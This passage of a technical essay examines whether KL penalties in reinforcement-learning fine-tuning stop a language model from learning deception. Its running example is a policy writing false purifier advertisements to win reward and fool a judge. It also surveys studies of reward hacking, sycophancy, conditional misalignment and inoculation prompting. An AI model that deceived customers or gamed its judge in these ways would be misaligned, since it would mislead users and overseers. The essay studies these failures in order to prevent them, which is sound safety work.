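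Changing the reference's activations might avoid the need for rewriting. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a safety teacher by adding a direction associated with refusal to a model's activations at every token, so the steering continues throughout the answer, unlike an instruction that appears only at the start. Training on 100 harmful prompts reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 1.5%, with little change in general ability.

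A developer could try the same with an honesty direction like the one Huan and colleagues used on a model acting as a seller. If steering reduced the deceptive share of advertisements from half to one in 100, the total would rise from 6.9 to 10.8 nats, even if advertisements were no rarer. But SafeSteer applies its penalty to only 50 tokens associated with refusal, and no list that short could cover the words people use to deceive. No one seems to have published a test of steering or rewriting the reference for honesty under a KL penalty.

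### Penalising unusual summaries

Token probabilities mix what an answer claims with how it is worded. A second penalty could compare short summaries of the policy's answers with summaries of the reference's:

penalty = β · KL(answers) + β_s · KL(summaries)

Suppose one policy always writes deceptive advertisements, which adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Another gives honest answers with ordinary content, but in a new style that adds 15 nats. With a single β of 0.1, the honest policy loses 1.5 in reward and the deceptive one loses 0.69. Now suppose β is 0.02 and β_s is 0.2, and the summary of every deceptive output reads "an advertisement that claims the purifier removes carbon monoxide". The deceptive policy then loses 1.5 and the honest one loses 0.3.

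By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between the texts they summarise, so it is at most 6.9 nats for the advertisements. By applying the penalty to summaries, the developer can penalise unusual content heavily without also penalising unusual wording.

Summaries could add more if the developer compared them with better evidence than the reference model's own answers, such as real transcripts. Cohen and colleagues suspected that real teachers behave like their silent teacher much less often than the reference model predicts. If so, a count of silent conversations in real transcripts would justify a larger penalty than the model's probabilities do. But a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations is hard to count, and the developer would have to estimate the probability of any summary that never appears in the sample.

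The developer could also list the answer's claims and measure the probability that the reference assigns to each one in a neutral context. If an advertisement contained nine false claims and the reference gave each a probability of one in ten, they would add 20.7 nats to the penalty, the same as if the policy had stated them in a neutral voice. Writing in a sales voice would then no longer reduce the penalty, but true claims would also be penalised if the reference gave them low probability. A policy could still mislead through omission or implication even if every listed claim were true. This kind of summary-level penalty appears to be only a proposal so far.

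### Other divergences

The KL divergence rises slowly as a behaviour becomes rarer. The *chi-squared divergence* rises much faster, because it averages the probability ratio instead of the logarithm of the ratio:

χ²(π || π_ref) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers. The table compares the three measures for a policy that produces only one kind of answer, with the same relative probabilities as the reference gives to answers of that kind.

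| Reference's share of such answers | KL in nats | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| One in 100 | 4.6 | 99 | 0.99 |
| One in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 | 0.999 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | About a billion | Almost 1 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the chi-squared and KL penalties in a one-line change to direct preference optimisation. With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty lets an answer become at most roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference. With KL alone, the limit is roughly exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The paper's definition of the chi-squared penalty includes a factor of one half, which would make the deceptive advertisement's figure 499.5 instead of 999.

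The raw figures of 999 and 6.9 exaggerate the difference, since a developer would choose a different coefficient for each penalty. A fairer comparison allows the same amount of useful learning. Suppose that on some other prompt, a tenth of the reference's answers contain an honest improvement worth 0.3 in reward. With KL and a β of 0.1, the ideal policy includes the improvement 69% of the time. With chi-squared alone and a coefficient λ, the ideal share is

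p + Δ · p(1 − p) / (2λ)

up to a maximum of 1, where p is the reference's share and Δ is the reward advantage. Setting λ to 0.023 gives the same 69%. A deceptive advertisement with p = 0.001 and an advantage of 1 then makes up 2.3% of the ideal policy's answers, compared with 96% under KL. So chi-squared could be much better at suppressing rare deception. It wouldn't help where deception is common. If a tenth of the reference's debate speeches were deceptive and deception had the same advantage, the ideal policy would deceive every time.

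Chi-squared can also penalize harmless changes of wording very heavily. If a policy's preferred style makes each of its answers 10 nats less likely under the reference than under the policy, the probability ratio is about 22,000. The penalty for this style is then 22 times the penalty for deceptive advertisements under chi-squared, but only 1.4 times under KL.

Calculating chi-squared separately at each token and adding up the results would be less severe, but it would favour a slow change of frame. Entering the advertising frame in one token would add 499 to the penalty, entering it over about five tokens would add about 13, and spreading most of the change over 100 tokens would add about 6. A penalty on the whole answer doesn't favour slow changes in this way.

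Huang and colleagues prove that their method is robust when there is too little preference data to judge rare answers accurately. They assume that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random variation. If people consistently prefer a convincing lie, more data will only confirm that preference. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a judge that the policy can fool, although the tighter limit on rare answers would still apply.

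Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow for a reward that is wrong. They assume that the measured reward correlates with the true one on the reference's behaviour, with correlation ρ, and prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in measured reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Both rewards are measured in units of their standard deviation under the reference. Suppose the deceptive advertisements score five standard deviations above the reference's average. With a χ² of 999, the limit is positive only if ρ is above 0.987. A developer who required a positive limit would therefore reject this policy unless the judge was almost perfect on the reference's answers. But to know ρ, the developer would have to check a sample of those answers against the truth.

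In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this protection weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the assumed correlation. They instead trained the policy against that worst case and got better worst-case results in five test environments.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply chi-squared to *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This could keep the average penalty for a frame from shrinking as the text gets longer. In the 400-token advertisement, the ordinary KL penalty averages 0.017 nats per token. If each situation is the text so far, an occupancy version of KL compares how often the two models would reach that text. Every token after an abrupt advertising opening then has a log-ratio of at least 6.2 nats, so the average is around 6 or 7. A late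 or gradual opening would lower the average.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, so the occupancy penalty is equivalent to the ordinary KL penalty. They expect the two to differ in conversations with several turns and for agents that use tools. The difference mattered in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in dose gradually led to dangerous glucose levels. With the best ordinary KL penalty, the true reward was about the same as the reference policy's, while occupancy penalties raised it substantially. However, the developer has to train another model to estimate occupancy, and the policy could exploit that model's mistakes.

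In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The median score was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 for training with no penalty. With chi-squared, results also varied less between runs. The advantage over KL is small, and the experiment didn't measure honesty.

Total variation would be a poor replacement for KL because it barely depends on how rare a lie was under the reference. Raising a lie's frequency to one in ten gives a total variation of about 0.1, whether the lie started at one in a billion or one in 1,000. The KL is 1.75 nats in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, an action can become more likely than it was under the reference only if it maximises expected reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted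 person. If the highest-scoring answer is a lie, all the probability that the policy moves can go to that lie, however rare it was.

### When people ask for fiction or advocacy

A stricter penalty could also make a model worse at legitimate tasks. Novelists need characters who lie, and a shop owner may need a lively product description. If the developer scores all text against a sober, factual context, every invented detail in a story adds to the penalty.

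Setting the penalty according to the request avoids some of this. A classifier that reads only the request is also harder to exploit, since the policy can't change what the user wrote. But it will make mistakes. Suppose it treats 5% of factual questions as creative requests and gives them a β of 0.1 instead of 0.3. If lies have a one-point advantage on every question, the ideal policy deceives on 96% of the mislabelled questions and 2.7% of the others, or about 7% overall. The mislabelled questions account for nearly two thirds of the deception. This happens even if the policy doesn't understand the classifier, because the weaker penalty applies to those questions throughout training.

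The label also doesn't determine which claims the answer may make. If a shop owner asks for an advertisement for the purifier, the request is legitimate, but a false statement about carbon monoxide could still endanger a customer. Because the request already calls for a sales voice, the reference might deceive half the time, and the policy's penalty for deception would then be only 0.7 nats. An instruction to write a lively advertisement using only the supplied facts could make the reference's false claims rarer, but not its advertisements. If it reduced the deceptive share from half to one in 50, the penalty for deception would rise to 3.9 nats, while the penalty for the sales voice would stay near zero.

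Fu and colleagues used separate instructions in a similar way, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. The more effective instructions they compared made models safer without making them refuse more harmless requests. This is encouraging, but their training requests were already labelled as harmful or harmless, and refusal is easier to recognise than deception.

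In a debate, the developer could instruct the reference model to defend its assigned side without inventing evidence. A general instruction to give the correct answer would penalise every argument for the wrong side, including accurate quotations that help the judge compare the two sides. The narrower instruction would still place little penalty on selective use of true evidence, so the judge would need the opposing debater to supply what was left out.

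## Can the reference be made honest in every frame?

A developer could change the reference model instead of the penalty. If the reference almost never deceived, in advertisements or anywhere else, a deceptive policy would have a high KL divergence whatever opening it used. But the developer would first have to find nearly all the dishonest text. In the purifier example, removing 99% of the deceptive advertisements raises the divergence only from 6.9 to 11.5 nats.

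### What a filter adds to the penalty

Let h(x, y) be the estimated probability that answer y to prompt x is honest, perhaps from a classifier. The *honesty-filtered reference* is

π_H(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · h(x, y) / Z_H(x)

where Z_H(x), the average of h over the reference's answers, makes the probabilities sum to one. If most answers are honest, an answer with h = 0.01 becomes about 100 times rarer. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's answers gives

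KL(π || π_H) = KL(π || π_ref) + E[log(1/h)] + log Z_H

Because Z_H does not depend on the policy, filtering the reference has the same effect on training as subtracting β · log(1/h) from the reward. At a β of 0.1, an answer with h = 0.01 loses 0.46. The filter is in effect an extra reward for honesty, and a policy can learn to fool the classifier behind it, as it can any other reward model. The deduction also shrinks with β, so a developer who lowers β to speed up training weakens the filter too. Replacing h with a power of h would offset this, but would also increase the penalty on honest answers that the classifier scores low.

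The filter puts most of the new penalty on the lie itself. Let V(s) be the average of h over the ways the reference might complete a text that begins with s. The filtered probability of the next token is then

π_H(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) · V(s_t, y_t) / V(s_t)

Suppose h is 1 for honest answers and 0.01 for deceptive ones. V is close to 1 before the answer begins, about 0.5 once an advertisement is under way, and 0.01 once the answer is deceptive. Entering the advertising frame now takes 6.9 nats instead of 6.2, and deceiving the customer within it takes 4.6 instead of 0.7. V is an average over every possible continuation, so a developer would have to estimate it with another model or instead deduct β · log(1/h) from the reward at the end of the answer.

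### How much the filter can miss

The table assumes that a deceptive advertisement earns one more point of reward than any other answer. The last two columns give the share of the ideal policy's answers that are deceptive.

| Deceptive text the filter misses | Probability left | Minimum KL in nats | Deceptive at β = 0.1 | Deceptive at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.001 | 6.9 | 96% | Almost 100% |
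| 10% | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0000001 | 16.1 | 0.2% | 98% |

Each tenfold improvement in the filter adds 2.3 nats. Filtering could be enough at a β of 0.1, where a filter that misses one deceptive answer in 1,000 makes the ideal policy almost honest. At a β of 0.05, even a filter that misses one in 10,000 hardly helps. For deceptive advertisements to reach the 20.7 nats of the nine sober lies, the filter could miss only one in a million.

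An average miss rate can also be misleading, because the policy needs only the lies that convince the judge. Suppose a tenth of the deceptive advertisements are subtle enough to convince it, and the filter catches every crude one but only half of the subtle ones. The filter then misses 5% of the deceptive text overall, but it only halves the probability of a convincing lie, which adds 0.7 nats to the KL divergence. Filters seem likely to fail this way, since whatever makes a lie hard for the judge to detect may also make it hard for the filter to detect.

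To show that the filter misses fewer than 0.1% of deceptive answers, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 of them and have it catch every one, by the same 3/N limit as for sampled answers. Each frame would need its own test set of that size, because a filter that works on sober answers may miss far more deception in testimonials or debate speeches.

### Deleting text and correcting it

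The formula describes filtering a model's outputs. A developer could instead delete dishonest documents from the training data and train a new reference on the rest, but the new model's probabilities would depend on how it generalises from the remaining documents. For example, deleting 99% of deceptive advertisements would not necessarily reduce the rate of deception in the model's advertisements by 99%.

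No published work appears to have filtered pretraining data for honesty and then measured deception in different frames. The closest large experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, removed most discussion of AI systems from the data. Its blocklist, which also covered hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented scenarios, some of which involved deception.

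Filtering the training data reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data, at about 1% of the total, reduced them to 9%. On scenarios with no matching synthetic documents, the rates were 40% with the original data, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents. If these models served as references, a policy that always chose the misaligned action on the first set of scenarios would have a KL divergence of at least 0.8 nats from the model trained on the original data, 1.2 from the filtered one and 2.4 from the one with added documents. The differences persisted after later training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the original-data model.

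This is better evidence for adding good examples than for deleting bad ones, though the filter selected text by topic rather than by dishonesty. Tice and colleagues also found that a model given extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better after the later training than the unfiltered model did. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

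Epifano (2026) compared deletion with correction in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat made it misaligned on unrelated questions. Before training, Epifano either deleted a random selection of the bad answers or replaced each selected answer with a correct one to the same question.

| Bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
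|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

An ideal filter that removed half of the misaligned probability would raise the KL penalty for always misbehaving by about 0.7 nats. Correcting half the bad answers raised it by about that much, while deleting them raised it by 0.08. The match for correction may be a coincidence, but deleting only half clearly did much less than an ideal filter would. Paraphrasing a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit, so the correct content seems to matter. To make the reference honest, these results favour rewriting a false advertisement as a true one over deleting it.

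The developer also has to find the right documents. Epifano tried a method for locating the bad answers, but it failed on held-out data. Epifano also cites Lee and colleagues, who found that for six of seven behaviours, removing the documents that seemed most responsible did no better than removing random ones. The classifier in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sorts examples by whether training on many like them would contribute to misalignment. That is closer to what a data filter should test than whether the example itself is false.

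Clean text can make the bad examples that survive a filter more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write lists of numbers for a user named Michael, under an instruction to answer in German. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

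Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the 5,000 lists, so nothing in training links German to the name in particular. Lists for other users show that the task alone doesn't require German, and the link shifts to the name. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with archaic bird names, without any hidden signal from a teacher model.

A filter for honesty could produce the same contrast. If the deceptive text it misses is mostly advertising and the honest text it keeps is mostly sober in tone, filtering may strengthen the link the model learns between deception and the advertising voice. Including honest advertisements in the training data would weaken that link and raise the KL penalty for deceiving within the advertising frame, even if advertisements stayed just as common.

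### What to do with fiction

A filter that removed every false sentence from the reference's training data would remove most novels. The reference would be worse at writing stories, and a KL penalty would push the policy to be worse at it too. The policy might also understand lying less well, which matters if it has to spot lies in an opponent's speech.

When the filter scores outputs, it can take the request into account. A story about a miraculous purifier should get a high h if someone asked for a story, and a low h if a customer asked about carbon monoxide and got the story without a label. Pretraining documents have no request attached, and a model trained on a novel may learn to give a character's lie as an answer.

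The developer could therefore keep such text and mark it. During training, every document would carry a label, "honest" or "not honest", and the reference would always run with the honest label in place. By Bayes' rule, an ideal learner would then predict

π(y | honest, x) = π(y|x) · P(honest | x, y) / P(honest | x)

This is the filtered reference again, with the labels supplying h. Labels that are wrong for 1% of the deceptive text have the same effect as a filter that misses 1% of it. In principle, the honest label still works after an advertising opening, although its effect on a real model may weaken as the answer goes on.

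Labelling leaves the dishonest frame in the model, and a policy might enter it. Suppose the policy can write the "not honest" label itself, and the reference gives that label a probability of one in a million after an ordinary question. Suppose half of the answers after the label deceive, compared with one in 100,000 without it. The total probability of deception is then 0.0000105, a surprisal of 11.46 nats. Preventing the policy from ever producing the label raises the surprisal only to 11.51 nats. Almost all the risk that remains after labelling comes from deception that has spread from labelled text to unlabelled answers.

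### Inoculation prompting

Experiments on *inoculation prompting* give some idea of how much leaks. The method adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, then leaves the request out when the model is used. Most of these experiments concern broad misalignment, such as harmful advice or hostile views, and few measure deception.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first showed the idea with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. They then trained models on three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment, including one of insecure code. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated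 the misalignment on ordinary prompts.

They think the method works because the request makes the bad text less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Irrelevant prompts had little effect, which supports this. The general prompt prevented broad misalignment, but the models still learned the specific habit in the data and wrote insecure code without the request. To keep a reference from deceiving customers, a developer would need a prompt that describes that deception.

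Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, tested four specific habits. The closest to dishonesty was sycophancy, which they measured by how often a small Gemma model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Most prompts that told the model during training that the user was correct made it less sycophantic later, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

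### Misalignment behind contextual cues

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) that such models can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembles their training data. They found this in models trained with inoculation prompting, models trained on a mix of bad and good data, and models given good training at the end.

| Training | Misaligned on ordinary prompts | Misaligned with a cue |
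|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Close to zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Close to zero | 7.1% |

The cue in the first three rows was an instruction to put the answer in a code template. In the last row it was a remark that the request was for a class. With an inoculation prompt about role-play, even prompts with the opposite meaning could bring the unwanted persona back, although this varied greatly between training runs.

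If the first GPT-4o model were a reference, ordinary tests would suggest that a policy needs at least 5.5 nats of divergence to misbehave every time. With the cue, it could need as little as 1.5 nats. But the experimenters supplied the cues, and a policy would have to write its own. It is unknown how much divergence writing the cue would add, or whether a cue works as well in the model's answer as in its prompt.

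Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. They then asked unrelated questions under the same system prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under prompts with similar or opposite wording. In a related test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written-out reasoning cut the rate of misaligned answers under the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

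### Later repairs

Several groups have since tried to stop the behaviour from leaking. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added clean examples under many different prompts, including some that forbade the unwanted behaviour. They drew these examples from a clean 5% of the data and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six tests, including one for sycophancy, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation prompting.

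They also found that labelling bad examples as clean made the behaviour leak much more, while labelling clean examples as bad had little effect. A developer who labels text for honesty should therefore mark doubtful passages as dishonest. Deleting these passages would discard useful text, but if they are labelled instead, the model can still learn from them.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a removable set of weights. They trained these weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, kept them attached and fixed while other weights learned the task, and then removed them. Far fewer unexpected prompts brought the behaviour back. But the basic version lost more of the behaviour they wanted to keep, and the version that kept the most had more of these triggering prompts. Unlike a prompt, the weights also worked for behaviour that the original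 model refused to show on request, including hate speech. This could be useful for honesty, because a well-trained assistant may refuse to lie when asked.

Another approach ties the behaviour to a new token that the developer can block. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode marked by such a token. They then trained it on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, it gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not seen the documents.

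The boundary did not hold well. Telling the model directly that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate to 0.51, and "simulation mode" raised it to 0.43. None of these phrases had any effect before the training on harmful advice. Adding more documents did not reliably help. O'Brien and colleagues got the lowest rates with about 300 million tokens of documents and higher rates with 1.8 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on harmful advice and about as well on broader misalignment.

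*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) got a tighter boundary by first teaching a frozen model the token's meaning. The training data was about 1,000 pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. Africa and Holmes removed the token before deployment. On their main tasks, typing an English description of the trait produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, compared with 12–32% with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method.

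The results for sycophancy were much worse. Without any label in the prompt, Qwen agreed with a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time, barely less than the 29.8% without inoculation. The method also failed on harassment. Sycophancy is the closest of these traits to telling a judge what the judge will approve of, so the method can't yet make the reference honest.

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait rather than deleting it. An automated search for system prompts, with access to the weights, brought much of it back in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. Every prompt that worked was highly irregular or asked directly for bad advice. A KL penalty protects fairly well against irregular text, because a string of 20 tokens that each have a probability of one in 50,000 would add 216 nats. It protects much less against a natural phrase such as "quarantine mode",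 which reinforcement learning would also tend to find first.

### An imitator that takes the lowest estimate

A filter needs someone to recognise dishonest text. Cohen and colleagues, whose experiment produced the silent teacher, propose a reference that needs only a trustworthy person to imitate. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the person, so it gives some probability to an action if any plausible model does. The *pessimistic imitator* takes the lowest probability instead:

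ν(a|s) = the minimum of M(a|s) over all plausible models M

Here a is the next action, or token, and s is everything so far. The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

Suppose three plausible models of an honest adviser give the false "Yes" about the purifier probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0001. Their equally weighted average is 0.04, so always saying "Yes" has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats. Using the minimum, 0.0001, instead of the average raises the divergence to 9.2 nats. The minimum for "No" is 0.9. The two minimums add up to 0.9001, and the imitator asks the adviser the remaining 10% or so of the time.

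The guarantee holds whenever the plausible models include the true one, μ, which gives the person's actual probabilities. The proof takes one line. Since ν(a|s) ≤ μ(a|s) for every action,

KL(π || ν) = E[log π − log ν] ≥ E[log π − log μ] = KL(π || μ)

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which an ordinary reference does not guarantee. If the person would never take some action, the imitator also gives it zero probability, so no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it.

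One appeal of the pessimistic imitator is how it would handle changes of frame. An honest adviser rarely begins with text that reads like an advertisement, so there is little evidence about what the adviser would write next. Averaging over models fills that gap with guesses, some of them dishonest. The pessimistic imitator gives a false claim no more than the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it, even after an opening like an advertisement's.

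Ensuring that the true model counts as plausible takes a lot of computation. A model is in the plausible set if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is below δ times its initial weight. If the shortest program for the person's behaviour were 1,000 bits long, its initial weight would be 2^(−1000), and 99% confidence would need an α of about 10^(−303), so the imitator would have to compare an astronomical number of programs. Cohen and colleagues call the method intractable and leave open how to approximate it.

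A small ensemble of language models would be the obvious substitute, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. Models trained on the same web pages may all have learned that advertisements exaggerate. If five such models gave deceptive advertisements probabilities between 0.0008 and 0.0012, taking the lowest probability would raise the KL divergence only from about 6.9 to 7.1 nats.

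The imitator also has to stop and ask, and a policy anchored to it may have to do the same. If the models disagreed enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, a 400-token answer would have only a 2% chance of finishing without a question. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time, so questions become rarer, but the decline can be slow. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop altogether.

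In their toy example, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million models of the agent and asked for help roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, many of which needed no decision. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The true agent was one of the models, and each decision had only four yes-or-no parts, so the example is weak evidence of how often a language model would have to ask for help.

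Even a perfect version would be only as honest as the person it imitated. If that person exaggerated when writing advertisements, the true model would too, and the proof would permit a policy to exaggerate just as much. The developer would need people who stay honest when they write sales copy, argue an assigned side of a debate or answer in character. These people would also need to stay honest when continuing a text that someone else began dishonestly, because a policy can put the imitator in that position.
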